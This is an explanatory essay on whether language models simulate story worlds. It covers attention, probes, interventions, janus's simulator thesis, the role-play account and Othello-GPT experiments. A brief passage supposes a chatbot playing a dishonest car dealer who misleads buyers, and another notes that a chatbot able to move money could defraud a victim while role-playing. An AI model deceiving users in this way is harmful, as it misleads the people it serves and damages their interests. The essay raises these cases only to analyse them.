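# Language models as world simulators, and whether the stories they generate are stored as a model of a world

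## How a language model writes a story

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Run repeatedly on its own output, it can write stories in which a house keeps its floor plan and a character keeps her limp for many pages. Researchers disagree about why these details persist. Some describe the model as a simulator of the world in the story. Others say that it continues text, and that any world is in the reader's head. The dispute is easier to follow with an understanding of how the model works and a story short enough to check every claim against.

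### Mara, Oswin and the key

In the story, Mara puts a brass key in a blue tin and gives the tin to Oswin. Oswin takes the key out and puts it in his pocket.

A *stated* fact appears in the text, such as the key being brass. An *implied* fact follows from the events though no sentence contains it, such as the tin now being empty. An *open* fact is still undecided, such as what the key opens. A door, a clock case and a diary all fit the text so far, and the next sentence could name any of them. The line between implied and open facts is slightly blurry. The tin might have held a button as well as the key, and a reader who calls it empty is assuming that the story would have mentioned the button.

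Andreas's lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024) draws similar distinctions with an older example, in which Janet and Penny go to a store to buy a present for Jack. Andreas represents what a listener has learned so far as a graph, in which the nodes are people and things and the links are their relations. The graph leaves out whatever is undecided, such as whether the toy top in the store is purple or whether Jack is already there. Each new sentence updates the graph. After "She gave it to him", the graph shows that Jack has the top and Janet no longer does, although the sentence doesn't mention the second change.

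A writer who understands the situation poorly makes mistakes in such updates. Andreas gives an example from 2020, when GPT-3, then a leading model, continued the Janet and Penny passage. After Penny objects that Jack already has a top, GPT-3 has her add that he will get a top, and has Janet promise to buy him one. The right people speak in the right order and on the right subject, but the exchange makes no sense. Andreas notes that newer models get this example right, though it is unclear what changed inside them.

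### One token at a time

Language models work on *tokens*, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 for Llama 2, a model family from 2023, and 201,088 for gpt-oss, from 2025. A common word such as "key" is usually one token, while a rare name like "Oswin" may well take two or three.

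The *context* is the text a model works from, which includes what someone has given it and what it has written so far. Its maximum length is now enough for most fiction. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, lists documented limits of 131,072 tokens for the larger gpt-oss model and 1,050,000 for another model.

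Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, treat a language model, in formal terms, as a conditional probability distribution:

P(next token | context).

The upright bar means "given", so the formula stands for the probability of each possible next token given the context so far. If we add "Oswin shakes the tin. It" to the story of Mara and Oswin, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The token "makes" might get 0.4, "is" 0.2 and "rattles" 0.05 (made-up figures), with the rest spread thinly over all the other tokens.

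A separate and very simple routine then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. This is *sampling*. If the draw was "makes", the model computes a fresh distribution for "It makes", in which "no" is now a strong candidate, and so on until the story ends. The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the steps:

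P(makes no sound | context) = P(makes | context) × P(no | context, makes) × P(sound | context, makes no).

Because the draw is random, two runs from the same point can produce different stories. The key might open a clock case in one and a door in the other. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible continuations as a tree that branches at every token, with each run following a single path. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the player asks a chatbot to think of an object, gives up, and asks what it was. They write that if the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

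A chatbot is a modified version of the plain model described so far, and the difference matters when interpreting experiments. A *base model* has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A *chat model* is a base model that its developers have trained further, commonly on human judgements of its replies. They run it inside a format of alternating turns, so that the text it continues is a conversation with an assistant.

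### Weights, activations and attention

The model computes the probabilities from two kinds of numbers. The *weights* are set during training and stay fixed while the model writes. The *activations* are temporary numbers that the model computes from the context as it processes each token.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion weights, of which it uses 15 billion for any one token. Every token passes in turn through 48 layers, or stages of computation, and after each layer it has a list of 4,096 activations. That makes roughly 197,000 numbers per token, and several million for a text as short as Mara's story. If the model works out anything about this particular tin beyond the words themselves, the result has to be somewhere among these numbers.

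Solar Open 2 is a *transformer*, as are most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, each layer takes a token's list of activations, h, and adds two things to it:

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP, a small network inside each layer, processes each token separately, so information can pass from one token to another only through *attention*.

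Attention works as follows. From each token's activations the layer computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value (this "key" is jargon and has nothing to do with Mara's). The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, d_k, to keep them in a workable range. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values, each counted according to its share:

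Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, compares attention to looking something up in memory by its address. The query is the request, the keys are the addresses, and the values are the contents stored there. A layer does many of these look-ups in parallel, each by an *attention head* with its own weights.

Each token can look up information only from itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a share of zero, and language models in this tradition do the same. The activations at the word "tin" in Mara's first sentence, when the key is going in, therefore depend only on the words up to that point, and later events in the story don't change them. Once Oswin has taken the key out, any record that the tin is empty must be in the activations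 at later tokens. When the model reaches "It", it must either look up that record or work out again from the two sentences that the tin is empty.

### Probes and interventions

Nobody labels the activations, so finding out whether such a record exists takes some contrivance. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover one piece of information from the activations. Andreas describes the procedure. The researcher collects many texts for which the true state of affairs is on file, freezes the weights of the language model, and runs the texts through it. Then the researcher trains the probe to predict from the activations whether some proposition, say "the tin is empty", is true at that point in the text, and tests it on situations that were not in its training. The most common form is linear,

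ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations at some token, W and b are the only numbers that this second training adjusts, and g turns the result into a prediction.

The probe has to be simple. A powerful classifier could work out that the tin is empty from activations that held little more than the wording of the story, so its success wouldn't show that the language model had tracked the events. Barez and colleagues recommend a check that goes back to 2019, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. If the two accuracies are close, a high score on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents the events.

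If the probe passes, the activations contain information about whether the tin is empty, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a thermometer on a car's bonnet shows quite well whether someone has just driven the car, but the car doesn't use that temperature.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that this danger is real, because probes can detect information that a network has no use for. The researchers trained small networks, older in design than the transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in these networks' activations about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from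 word representations carried over from earlier training. But in a further test, a probe could also detect a letter that the researchers had scattered at random through artificial strings.

Showing use takes an *intervention*: the researcher changes the activations and watches whether the output changes as predicted. One way is to erase. If w is the direction in which the probe finds "empty", the researcher replaces h with

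h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes the component of h along w and leaves the rest. Another is to swap, copying activations from a run on one text into a run on another. Erasing can damage other information along the way, and a model that carries on unharmed may hold a second copy elsewhere, so Barez and colleagues warn against reading "no effect" as "not used".

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give a clear example of the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. They trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the last one still open. A probe could recover the depth of nesting at each point, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, but erasing depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of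 the task. When they blocked only the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, the share of distant pairs that the networks got right fell by 0.967. Blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

The networks had two layers with one attention head each, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in large models. Further interventions also suggested that the attention step had itself used depth and distance, so the information may have gone unused afterwards only because the network no longer needed it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects: swapping some activations changed the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them.

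An intervention that works can reveal a good deal. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests the chat model Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories similar to Mara's. Two characters in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and the model must then say what one of them believes a container holds. In one story the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses different drinks, and the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned.

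The researchers copied the activations at the last token before the answer from the second run into the first. When they copied from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then those activations held the drink itself. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", as they had predicted, although that is right for neither story. At that stage the activations held something like "the drink that came first", and attention then retrieved the first drink from the first story. A model that merely passed the word "tea" along would not have produced "beer". The test covered only stories that follow one rigid template and that the model already answered correctly, but within those limits it shows what the activations hold and that the answer depends on it.

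Researchers could try the same swap on the tin. They would run the model on a second version of the story, in which Oswin leaves the key where it is, and copy the activations that seem to represent "not empty" into the model's run on the original. They would then check whether the model writes that the tin rattles when shaken.

A language model might continue Mara's story by having Oswin shake the tin, which makes no sound, and a page later having the key open a clock. Did the model's activations represent the tin as empty, and is that why the tin was silent? Did they represent what the key would open before the model generated the word "clock"? Or did the model only generate tokens that were likely to follow the earlier ones, without representing a world in which the story took place?

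## What it means to call a language model a simulator

The pseudonymous writer janus introduced the word "simulator" to this dispute in *Simulators*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. janus had spent long sessions with GPT-3, letting it continue texts for up to hundreds of pages, and had concluded that the usual categories of AI described it poorly.

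### A law of motion for text

Those categories come largely from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An *agent* chooses actions to achieve a goal, an *oracle* gives true answers to questions, and a *tool* does a particular job when someone uses it.

When GPT-3 writes about a smuggler who plans a border crossing step by step, the goal belongs to the smuggler, even though the text looks like the work of an agent. The network continues the story just as readily if a customs officer ruins the plan, and the character doesn't persist after the scene ends. janus also points out that developers train a base model by scoring its predictions against existing text, without having it continue its own output. The model therefore gets no reward for steering a text, even towards passages that are easier to predict.

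Training rewards a base model for likely continuations, whether or not they are true, so the model is not an oracle. If a peasant in a medieval tale explains why the Sun crosses the sky, a good predictor will give the peasant a wrong explanation. The word "tool" does not fit well either, because GPT-3 was useful for many jobs but its developers had trained it for none of them in particular.

janus compares the model instead to a law of physics. Newton's laws carry any arrangement of planets forward from one moment to the next. The laws stay the same whatever the arrangement, and they are not one of the planets. In the comparison, the model corresponds to the law and the context to the arrangement. Each new token moves the text one step forward in time, and the things that turn up in the resulting history are the *simulacra*.

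John Conway's Game of Life is a simpler example. A fixed rule switches the cells of a grid on and off, and under that rule a five-cell pattern called the glider moves diagonally across the grid. The rule produces this movement but doesn't itself move. In the same way, Mara, Oswin and the tin are simulacra, while the simulator is the trained model run step by step. A simulacrum can have plans, as Oswin may, or be inert, like the tin.

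Distinguishing the simulator from the characters it simulates helps readers avoid attributing a character's failings to the model. janus thinks people make this mistake when they ask GPT-3 a question in one way, get a poor answer and decide that GPT-3 lacks the knowledge. It is like concluding from a student's failed exam that the laws of physics, which govern the student's behavior, haven't learned the material. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Janus' Simulators* applies the same idea to feelings. If a chatbot says it likes the user, it does so because the character it is simulating would say that, and a chatbot simulating Darth Vader would threaten the user instead. janus generalizes the idea as the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to its own.

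The comparison with physics is imperfect for stories, as janus acknowledges. A physical law acts on a complete state, in which every planet has a definite position, but a page about Mara leaves out nearly everything about her. The model therefore has to treat the page as partial evidence and predict under uncertainty. janus thought such a simulation could still work, with details filled in as the text requires them. On that view, there is no reason to expect what the key opens to be fixed anywhere before the story mentions it.

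### Characters and their authors

Shanahan and colleagues turned this vocabulary into an account of chatbots as role-play. janus has described their paper as a restatement of the simulator ideas, so it is a development of the thesis and not independent support for it. On their account a chatbot built on a base model plays whatever part the opening of the conversation describes, and the part shifts as the conversation goes on. They prefer the image of a performer in improvised theatre to that of an actor with a script. The performer hasn't settled who the character is, and each line rules out some of the people it could have been. (Their game of twenty questions illustrates this.)

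The account suggests that regenerating a chatbot's replies can help distinguish between kinds of false statement. Suppose a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. It is playing an honest person with outdated information if it gives the same answer every time, but making up answers if they vary widely. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may be consistent within one conversation, but it will mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. A user can detect this deception by playing both buyers and comparing the replies.

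This account doesn't require anything inside the model to correspond to a character, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether anything does. They also limit the account to base models and warn that further training may blur the line between simulator and simulacra.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, does make claims about the inside. While predicting text, he argues, a model sometimes forms partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations then cause what the model writes. The reasoning starts from how people come to write things. An author has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I, and produces text that carries it out, so the probability of a text is

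p(text) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(text | I),

summed over every possible combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. Training exposes the model only to the text. But anyone who can work backwards from the text to the likely B, D and I is better placed to predict how it continues.

Andreas tried this out on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network, of an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 articles with no author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an author who believes A, 33% fitted one who believes B, and 36% fitted only an author who believes both. A probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the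 time.

That may be as good as anyone could do. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, an author who believes everything will open with five statements from the same set one time in sixteen, and will then look just like an A-author or a B-author. Authors who believe everything write a third of the articles, so in about 2% of cases no reader could tell which type of author wrote the article. The representation also affected the output. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

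Andreas's clearest example outside a toy experiment is a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 activations came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. Holding that activation at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints, respectively. Andreas describes such findings as covering narrow slices of an author's state of mind. He also denies that a model as a whole has beliefs, because the people who wrote its training text disagree with one another.

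In his account, a language model generating fiction simulates an author, who in turn imagines the tin. The activations may represent the sort of person who writes quiet stories about keys, and that alone would help predict the next sentence, even if the activations don't record where the key is.

### The argument, step by step

Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, state the boldest version of the thesis and name it the Simulator Hypothesis: a model trained to predict text will simulate the causal processes behind that text if the optimisation is strong enough. Their example is a dialogue, where predicting the next word may require simulating the speakers' thoughts. The reasoning behind the hypothesis comes to this:

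1. Processes in the world produce text.
2. A model that captures those processes can predict the text better.
3. Training finds models that capture them.
4. So running a trained model simulates those processes.

What a language model would simulate depends on which processes in the world produced the text. A news report comes from an event, a reporter and perhaps a witness. A writer at a desk made up Mara's story, including the tin. A model that reproduced that whole process would be simulating someone inventing Mara. Many writers begin a story about a key without knowing what it opens, and the model would simulate Mara's world only as far as the writer had worked it out.

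A text also rarely identifies the exact process that produced it. Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, gives the example of a passage that opens like a New York news report and has the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. Greenblatt judged from a few samples that an OpenAI model assigned about 90% probability to the passage coming from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The passage gave little basis for identifying which of the newspaper's writers wrote it, or when, so the model's prediction averages over all the possibilities. Greenblatt objects that "simulation" suggests one particular course of events, whereas the model's prediction covers many.

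For the claim that capturing the process improves prediction, there is some mathematics to lean on. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If q(t) is how often token t really follows some context and p(t) is the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

−Σ q(t) log p(t) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q), the entropy of q, measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and the model can't change it. KL(q‖p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. A perfect score therefore requires the right probabilities in every context, including those where the right answer depends on whether a tin is empty.

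The formula constrains the probabilities and leaves open how the model computes them. This is where critics raise shortcuts. A good deal of text is predictable from grammar, stock phrases and topic, and a model can collect most of the reward from those. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on where some object has got to, and that tracking the object would raise the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty on that token would fall by about 0.85 bits, which averages out at less than a thousandth of a bit per token. (The figures are made up, but the proportions seem plausible.)

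The usual reply is that once a model has learned the easy regularities, only the hard cases can improve its score, and the training text is too vast and varied for any list of phrases to cover. That is a fair point about the direction in which training pushes, but it doesn't establish how far any given model has got, or that following the events is always the best way to predict what remains. Greenblatt describes an artificial text in which the first 30 tokens are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, a scrambled fingerprint that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Whoever wrote such a text would have started with the second half, so stepping through the writer's process in page order doesn't help predict it. Crime writers often work backwards too, choosing the murderer before they work out the story that leads to the reveal.

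Experiments can test whether training finds models that capture the process. Andreas's toy encyclopedia and the product reviews show that it can find something like this without labels. But Andreas also gives an example in which GPT-3 writes that its narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother always made it for her as a child. He suggests that such failures may occur because models trained without labels often learn the wrong hidden causes, and because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, while planning can require a search of any length.

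Bereska and Gavves limit their hypothesis to models that have been optimised strongly enough. This makes it hard to refute, because any model that doesn't fit it can be called insufficiently optimised. Greenblatt thinks the limit of perfect prediction isn't worth reasoning about, because a model anywhere near it would be so far beyond human ability that the world would have changed drastically before anyone built one.

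Even if all this held, the conclusion would not yet follow, because predicting well and generating well are different abilities. Greenblatt illustrates the difference with a good model altered to include a marker that never occurs in real text. The altered model gives the marker a probability of 1% at every step and, once the marker has appeared, produces nothing else. On real text it predicts almost as well as before, with an extra penalty of −log 0.99, or about 0.01 in natural units, per token. But if it writes 1,000 tokens of its own, the probability that the marker never appears is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so almost every long output ends as gibberish. The example shows that small errors in prediction can ruin a long story, although no real training run would produce this particular defect. Greenblatt suggested, without much confidence, that the repetitive loops that models of the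 time fell into might be a real case.

One can also reproduce the results of a process without running the process. For example, one can predict the tide in a harbour by adding together regular waves whose sizes come from years of measurements there. The predictions are good, but the calculation does not represent the shape of the harbour or the path of the water. If someone builds a breakwater, the predictions may go wrong, and the calculation has no place to enter the breakwater, whereas a simulation of the moving water does. A language model's fluent output does not show whether the model is more like the tide calculation or the simulation. The way to tell is to change something and see whether the right consequences follow.

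### Is it only text?

A natural objection is that only the text is carried forward. One commenter under Greenblatt's post accepts this. On that reading, the text is the state of the simulation and the model supplies the rules by which the text changes, so the model need not contain a copy of the Earth.

Greenblatt answers that this makes the claim nearly empty. In a simulation of the planets, their present positions and velocities are enough to compute what happens next, regardless of how they got there. Statisticians call this the Markov property, and it makes the concept of a state useful. But any process has this property if its "state" includes its entire history, and a language model's state is the entire context. The commenter largely conceded this, and added that simulacra such as Mara can't exist purely in the text either, because someone has to infer them from the tokens.

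The exchange suggests a more precise question, whether the model reduces the context to something like a real state. One version of Mara's story could have Oswin take the key out of the tin and pocket it, while another has Mara take it out and drop it in his pocket. Both leave an empty tin and a key in Oswin's pocket. If the model works from that situation, it should make much the same predictions in both versions about what happens when someone shakes the tin, apart from differences in style and in what Oswin now thinks of Mara. If it works only from the wording, it may not. Researchers have pursued this question furthest with Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

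### Does the word add anything?

Some critics reject the vocabulary. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that nobody had disagreed with janus, and a commenter replied by listing several people who had. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the core thesis of janus's essay is wrong. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, granted that the essay exposed a large oversight in earlier speculation about AI, but thought that talk of models "simulating stuff" can give a false sense of understanding. Saying that a model wrote a cruel remark because it was simulating a cruel person, for instance, explains very little.

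Greenblatt prefers to talk about predictors and ask what the model would predict for the next token. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments and wrote that he and his co-authors had chosen "predictor" over "simulator" for many of the same reasons. The defence of janus's term there was that "predictor" is misleading too, because it leads people to ask whether the model is an agent that wants to reduce its prediction error, and they lose track of the difference between the model and the characters.

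Distinguishing a model from the characters it simulates helps explain an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans, which Andreas reports. The experiment used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary preamble, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A preamble that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, which still left 42% wrong, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. The weights were the same throughout, and the preambles contained no information about the test questions, so it makes sense to credit those scores to the characters.

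Someone who describes the model as a next-token predictor would have expected the same result, because the preamble is part of the context. On this evidence, the simulator vocabulary makes some facts easier to see but predicts nothing that the plainer description rules out. janus has since written that the essay's points are mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and that readers who find it controversial have mostly misunderstood it.

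Calling a language model a next-token predictor can also mislead, if someone adds "just". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, complains that readers took an earlier paper of his to mean that chatbots are just next-token predictors and therefore can't have beliefs. He had written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and wishes he had written "cast as". His own reservation about the word "belief" is instead that a simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full. "Next-token predictor" describes a model's task but not how the model does it, and a model whose only task is to predict tokens could still do it by keeping track of where the key is.

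### Three claims under one name

People who call a model a world simulator may mean any of three things, and it helps to give each a name.

*Resemblance* is the claim that a language model's output reads like an account of a world. Places stay where they were, objects behave consistently, and a reader can follow a character from room to room. The evidence is the text itself. Current models often meet this standard, and their doing so is compatible with every view of what goes on inside them.

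*Tracking* is the claim that the model represents the situation behind the text and uses that representation to write. If so, after Oswin takes the key out of the tin, something in the activations represents the empty tin, and the model relies on it when it writes that the tin is silent. The representation can be incomplete, and it needn't include anything the story leaves open. Andreas's account is a version of this claim, although he is more concerned with the minds of authors and characters than with physical objects.

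*World-running* is the claim that the model maintains a world in which facts are settled and events follow rules. In such a world, what the key opens is already settled while Mara is putting it in the tin. If Oswin drops the key in a river, it stays there and the clock stays locked. These facts hold whether or not a sentence mentions them. A computer game maintains a world like this for the objects in its memory. janus makes a weaker claim about language models, in which details are filled in on demand. Bereska and Gavves make a comparably strong claim, but it is about the causes of the text, which for a story are in the author's head.

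In a separate literature, "world simulator" refers to systems that generate video. OpenAI used the phrase in 2024 when it introduced Sora, a model that produces short films from written descriptions, and presented such models as a route to simulating the physical world. Because that claim concerns real physics, someone can check a clip of a falling tin against how tins fall. A story may have its own rules, so a floating tin is no error if the story has magic in it. Video also can't leave out as much. A film of Mara has to give every visible patch of the tin some colour, while a story never has to settle the tin's size, dents or contents. In both uses of the phrase, a convincing output doesn't reveal how the system produced it.

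### What the stronger claims have to show

Resemblance needs nothing beyond a reader. For tracking and world-running the evidence has to come from four places.

- **Something is held.** The activations must contain information about the situation, such as the tin being empty, that a probe could not simply pick up from the wording. World-running needs more, because it requires the same for facts the story has not yet stated, such as what the key opens.
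- **It is used.** Changing that information, and as little else as possible, must change the text in the way the claim predicts. Making Oswin's tin rattle by swapping activations would be a test of this kind.
- **It stays consistent under change.** When an event alters one fact, everything that depends on it has to change too, and the rest has to stay as it was. If Oswin gives the key to a stranger, it is no longer in his pocket, he can't open the clock with it a page later, and the tin is still blue.
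- **It affects what the model does.** A chatbot that can send email or move money acts outside the story, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that the victim of a fraud is no better off for learning that the chatbot was only playing a part. To show this, researchers have to compare a model's actions with and without the story in its context, and find that the difference follows from what is true in the story.

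## What counts as a model of a world

Whether a language model represents the situation in a story depends partly on what counts as representing it. The clearest answers come from closed domains such as board games and street maps, where researchers can work out the true state after any sequence of events and compare it with what a network has learned.

### States, histories and rules

Suppose a world contains only Mara's key, the tin and Oswin's pocket. It has two states, T (the key is in the tin) and P (the key is in the pocket), and it starts in T. Four events can happen. *Take* moves the key from the tin to the pocket, and *return* moves it back. Shaking the tin gives *rattle* in state T and *silence* in state P, and neither changes the state.

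An exact definition of such a world has three parts:

- a set of states, one of which, q₀, is the start;
- a transition rule δ, which gives the next state δ(q, a) when event a happens in state q, or rules that event out;
- a map from histories to states, which begins at q₀ and applies δ to each event in turn, so that q(sa) = δ(q(s), a) for any history s followed by an event a.

Let L(q) be the set of all sequences of events that can follow from state q. Histories that lead to the same state must then license the same continuations:

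if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(q(s₁)) = L(q(s₂)).

"Take" and "take, return, take" both leave the key in the pocket. Silence can come next after either of them, and a rattle can't.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to test networks that generate sequences. Let Lᵐ(s) be the set of continuations that network m might generate after history s, leaving out any with a step of negligible probability. The network has recovered the world if Lᵐ(s) = L(q(s)) for every possible history s.

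This is a condition on behaviour, and a big enough lookup table could meet it by listing what may follow each history. In the key world, exactly two events are possible in each state, so there are 2ⁿ histories of n events, and a table for histories of 20 events needs over a million rows. A program that tracks the state needs to store only T or P. It can also handle a history of 21 events, for which the table has no row.

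A collection of local heuristics is harder to tell apart from a model. One heuristic might allow silence whenever "take" is among the last three events. This heuristic fails if Oswin puts the key straight back, but a second heuristic about "return" can correct that error, and a third can correct the second's errors. With enough corrections, the collection handles nearly every common history, although nothing in it corresponds to where the key is.

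### Definitions that look inside the network

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, notes that "world model" has no agreed definition. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, the term usually means a component that designers build deliberately. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes a large network that learns a compressed representation of a game and how it changes. A much smaller network then uses this representation to choose actions. Language models are not designed with such a component, so the question is whether training has produced one.

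Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a definition for that case. A world w produces some data α(w), and the network turns the data into activations f₁(α(w)). Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, typically a linear probe, recovers that description from them:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

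Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the data are camera images, and the simplified description is the robot's position on a floor plan.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it off the raw data. For example, cities' rough locations can be recovered from counts of which words occur together, so a map of cities in a network's activations may not be something the network learned. A world model is *emergent* only if the output doesn't contain it in an equally simple form. A network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable has to represent that distinction, so that representation isn't emergent. A world model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output as the model predicts. It is *local* if it works only for some inputs, and they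 suspect that a general-purpose system will have only local world models.

This definition excludes the lookup table. They write that a table of move sequences could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful. However, they require only that the network represent the current state, and leave the effects of actions to later work. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires an internal state that changes approximately as the hidden state of the world does.

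Mitchell describes a scale by Andreas that clarifies the difference. A printed map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator that calculates gravity can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires only a map, while the transition rule in the formal definition requires at least an orrery. Mitchell tentatively places language models' tracking of who is doing what in a story at the orrery level.

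### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move is written as one square but can change the discs on several others.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. They did not give it the board or the rules. They trained one version on championship games, from a set of about 140,000, and another on 20 million computer-generated games in which the moves were legal but otherwise random. On games not used in training, the move rated most likely was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version, 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29%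 for an untrained network.

To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained a network on a new set of games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. A lookup table built from those games would have no rows for a game that opens with C5.

The researchers then looked for the board in the activations by training a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%. Mitchell was unimpressed at the time, because a probe of that kind might itself be computing the board from the list of moves.

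The interventions are better evidence. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, let the network finish computing, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in play and 1,000 that can't. Without the intervention, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the possible boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones, counting both missing and extra moves. With it, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06. The impossible boards are especially informative because no legal game leads to them, so the network can't have found the answer by recalling one.

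*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then showed that linear probes can recover the board if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for linear probes for black and white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so recovering a disc's colour requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum of activations can't do.

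Nanda and colleagues also simplified the intervention. They added the probe's direction for "mine" at a square to the activations in each layer to turn an opponent's disc there into one of the player's own. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove these results and failed.

Othello-GPT meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions about as well as any network so far. A linear probe can't read the board directly from the list of moves, many different boards allow the same next moves, and editing the represented board changes what the network predicts. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled boards.

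### The heuristics objection

A network can represent a game board accurately and still compute it in a messy way. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a 2024 blog post by a group of student researchers, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. The students found a neuron that marked B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 had just been played and B4 and C4 were occupied. Another neuron marked B4 as empty if B4 did not come before A4 in the move list. Such rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict one another, but a great many of them together nearly always produce the right board.

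Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well by adding circles to circles. The rules are specific to this board and would be of little use on a ten-by-ten one. She suspects that people form more abstract models because they can't remember so many special cases.

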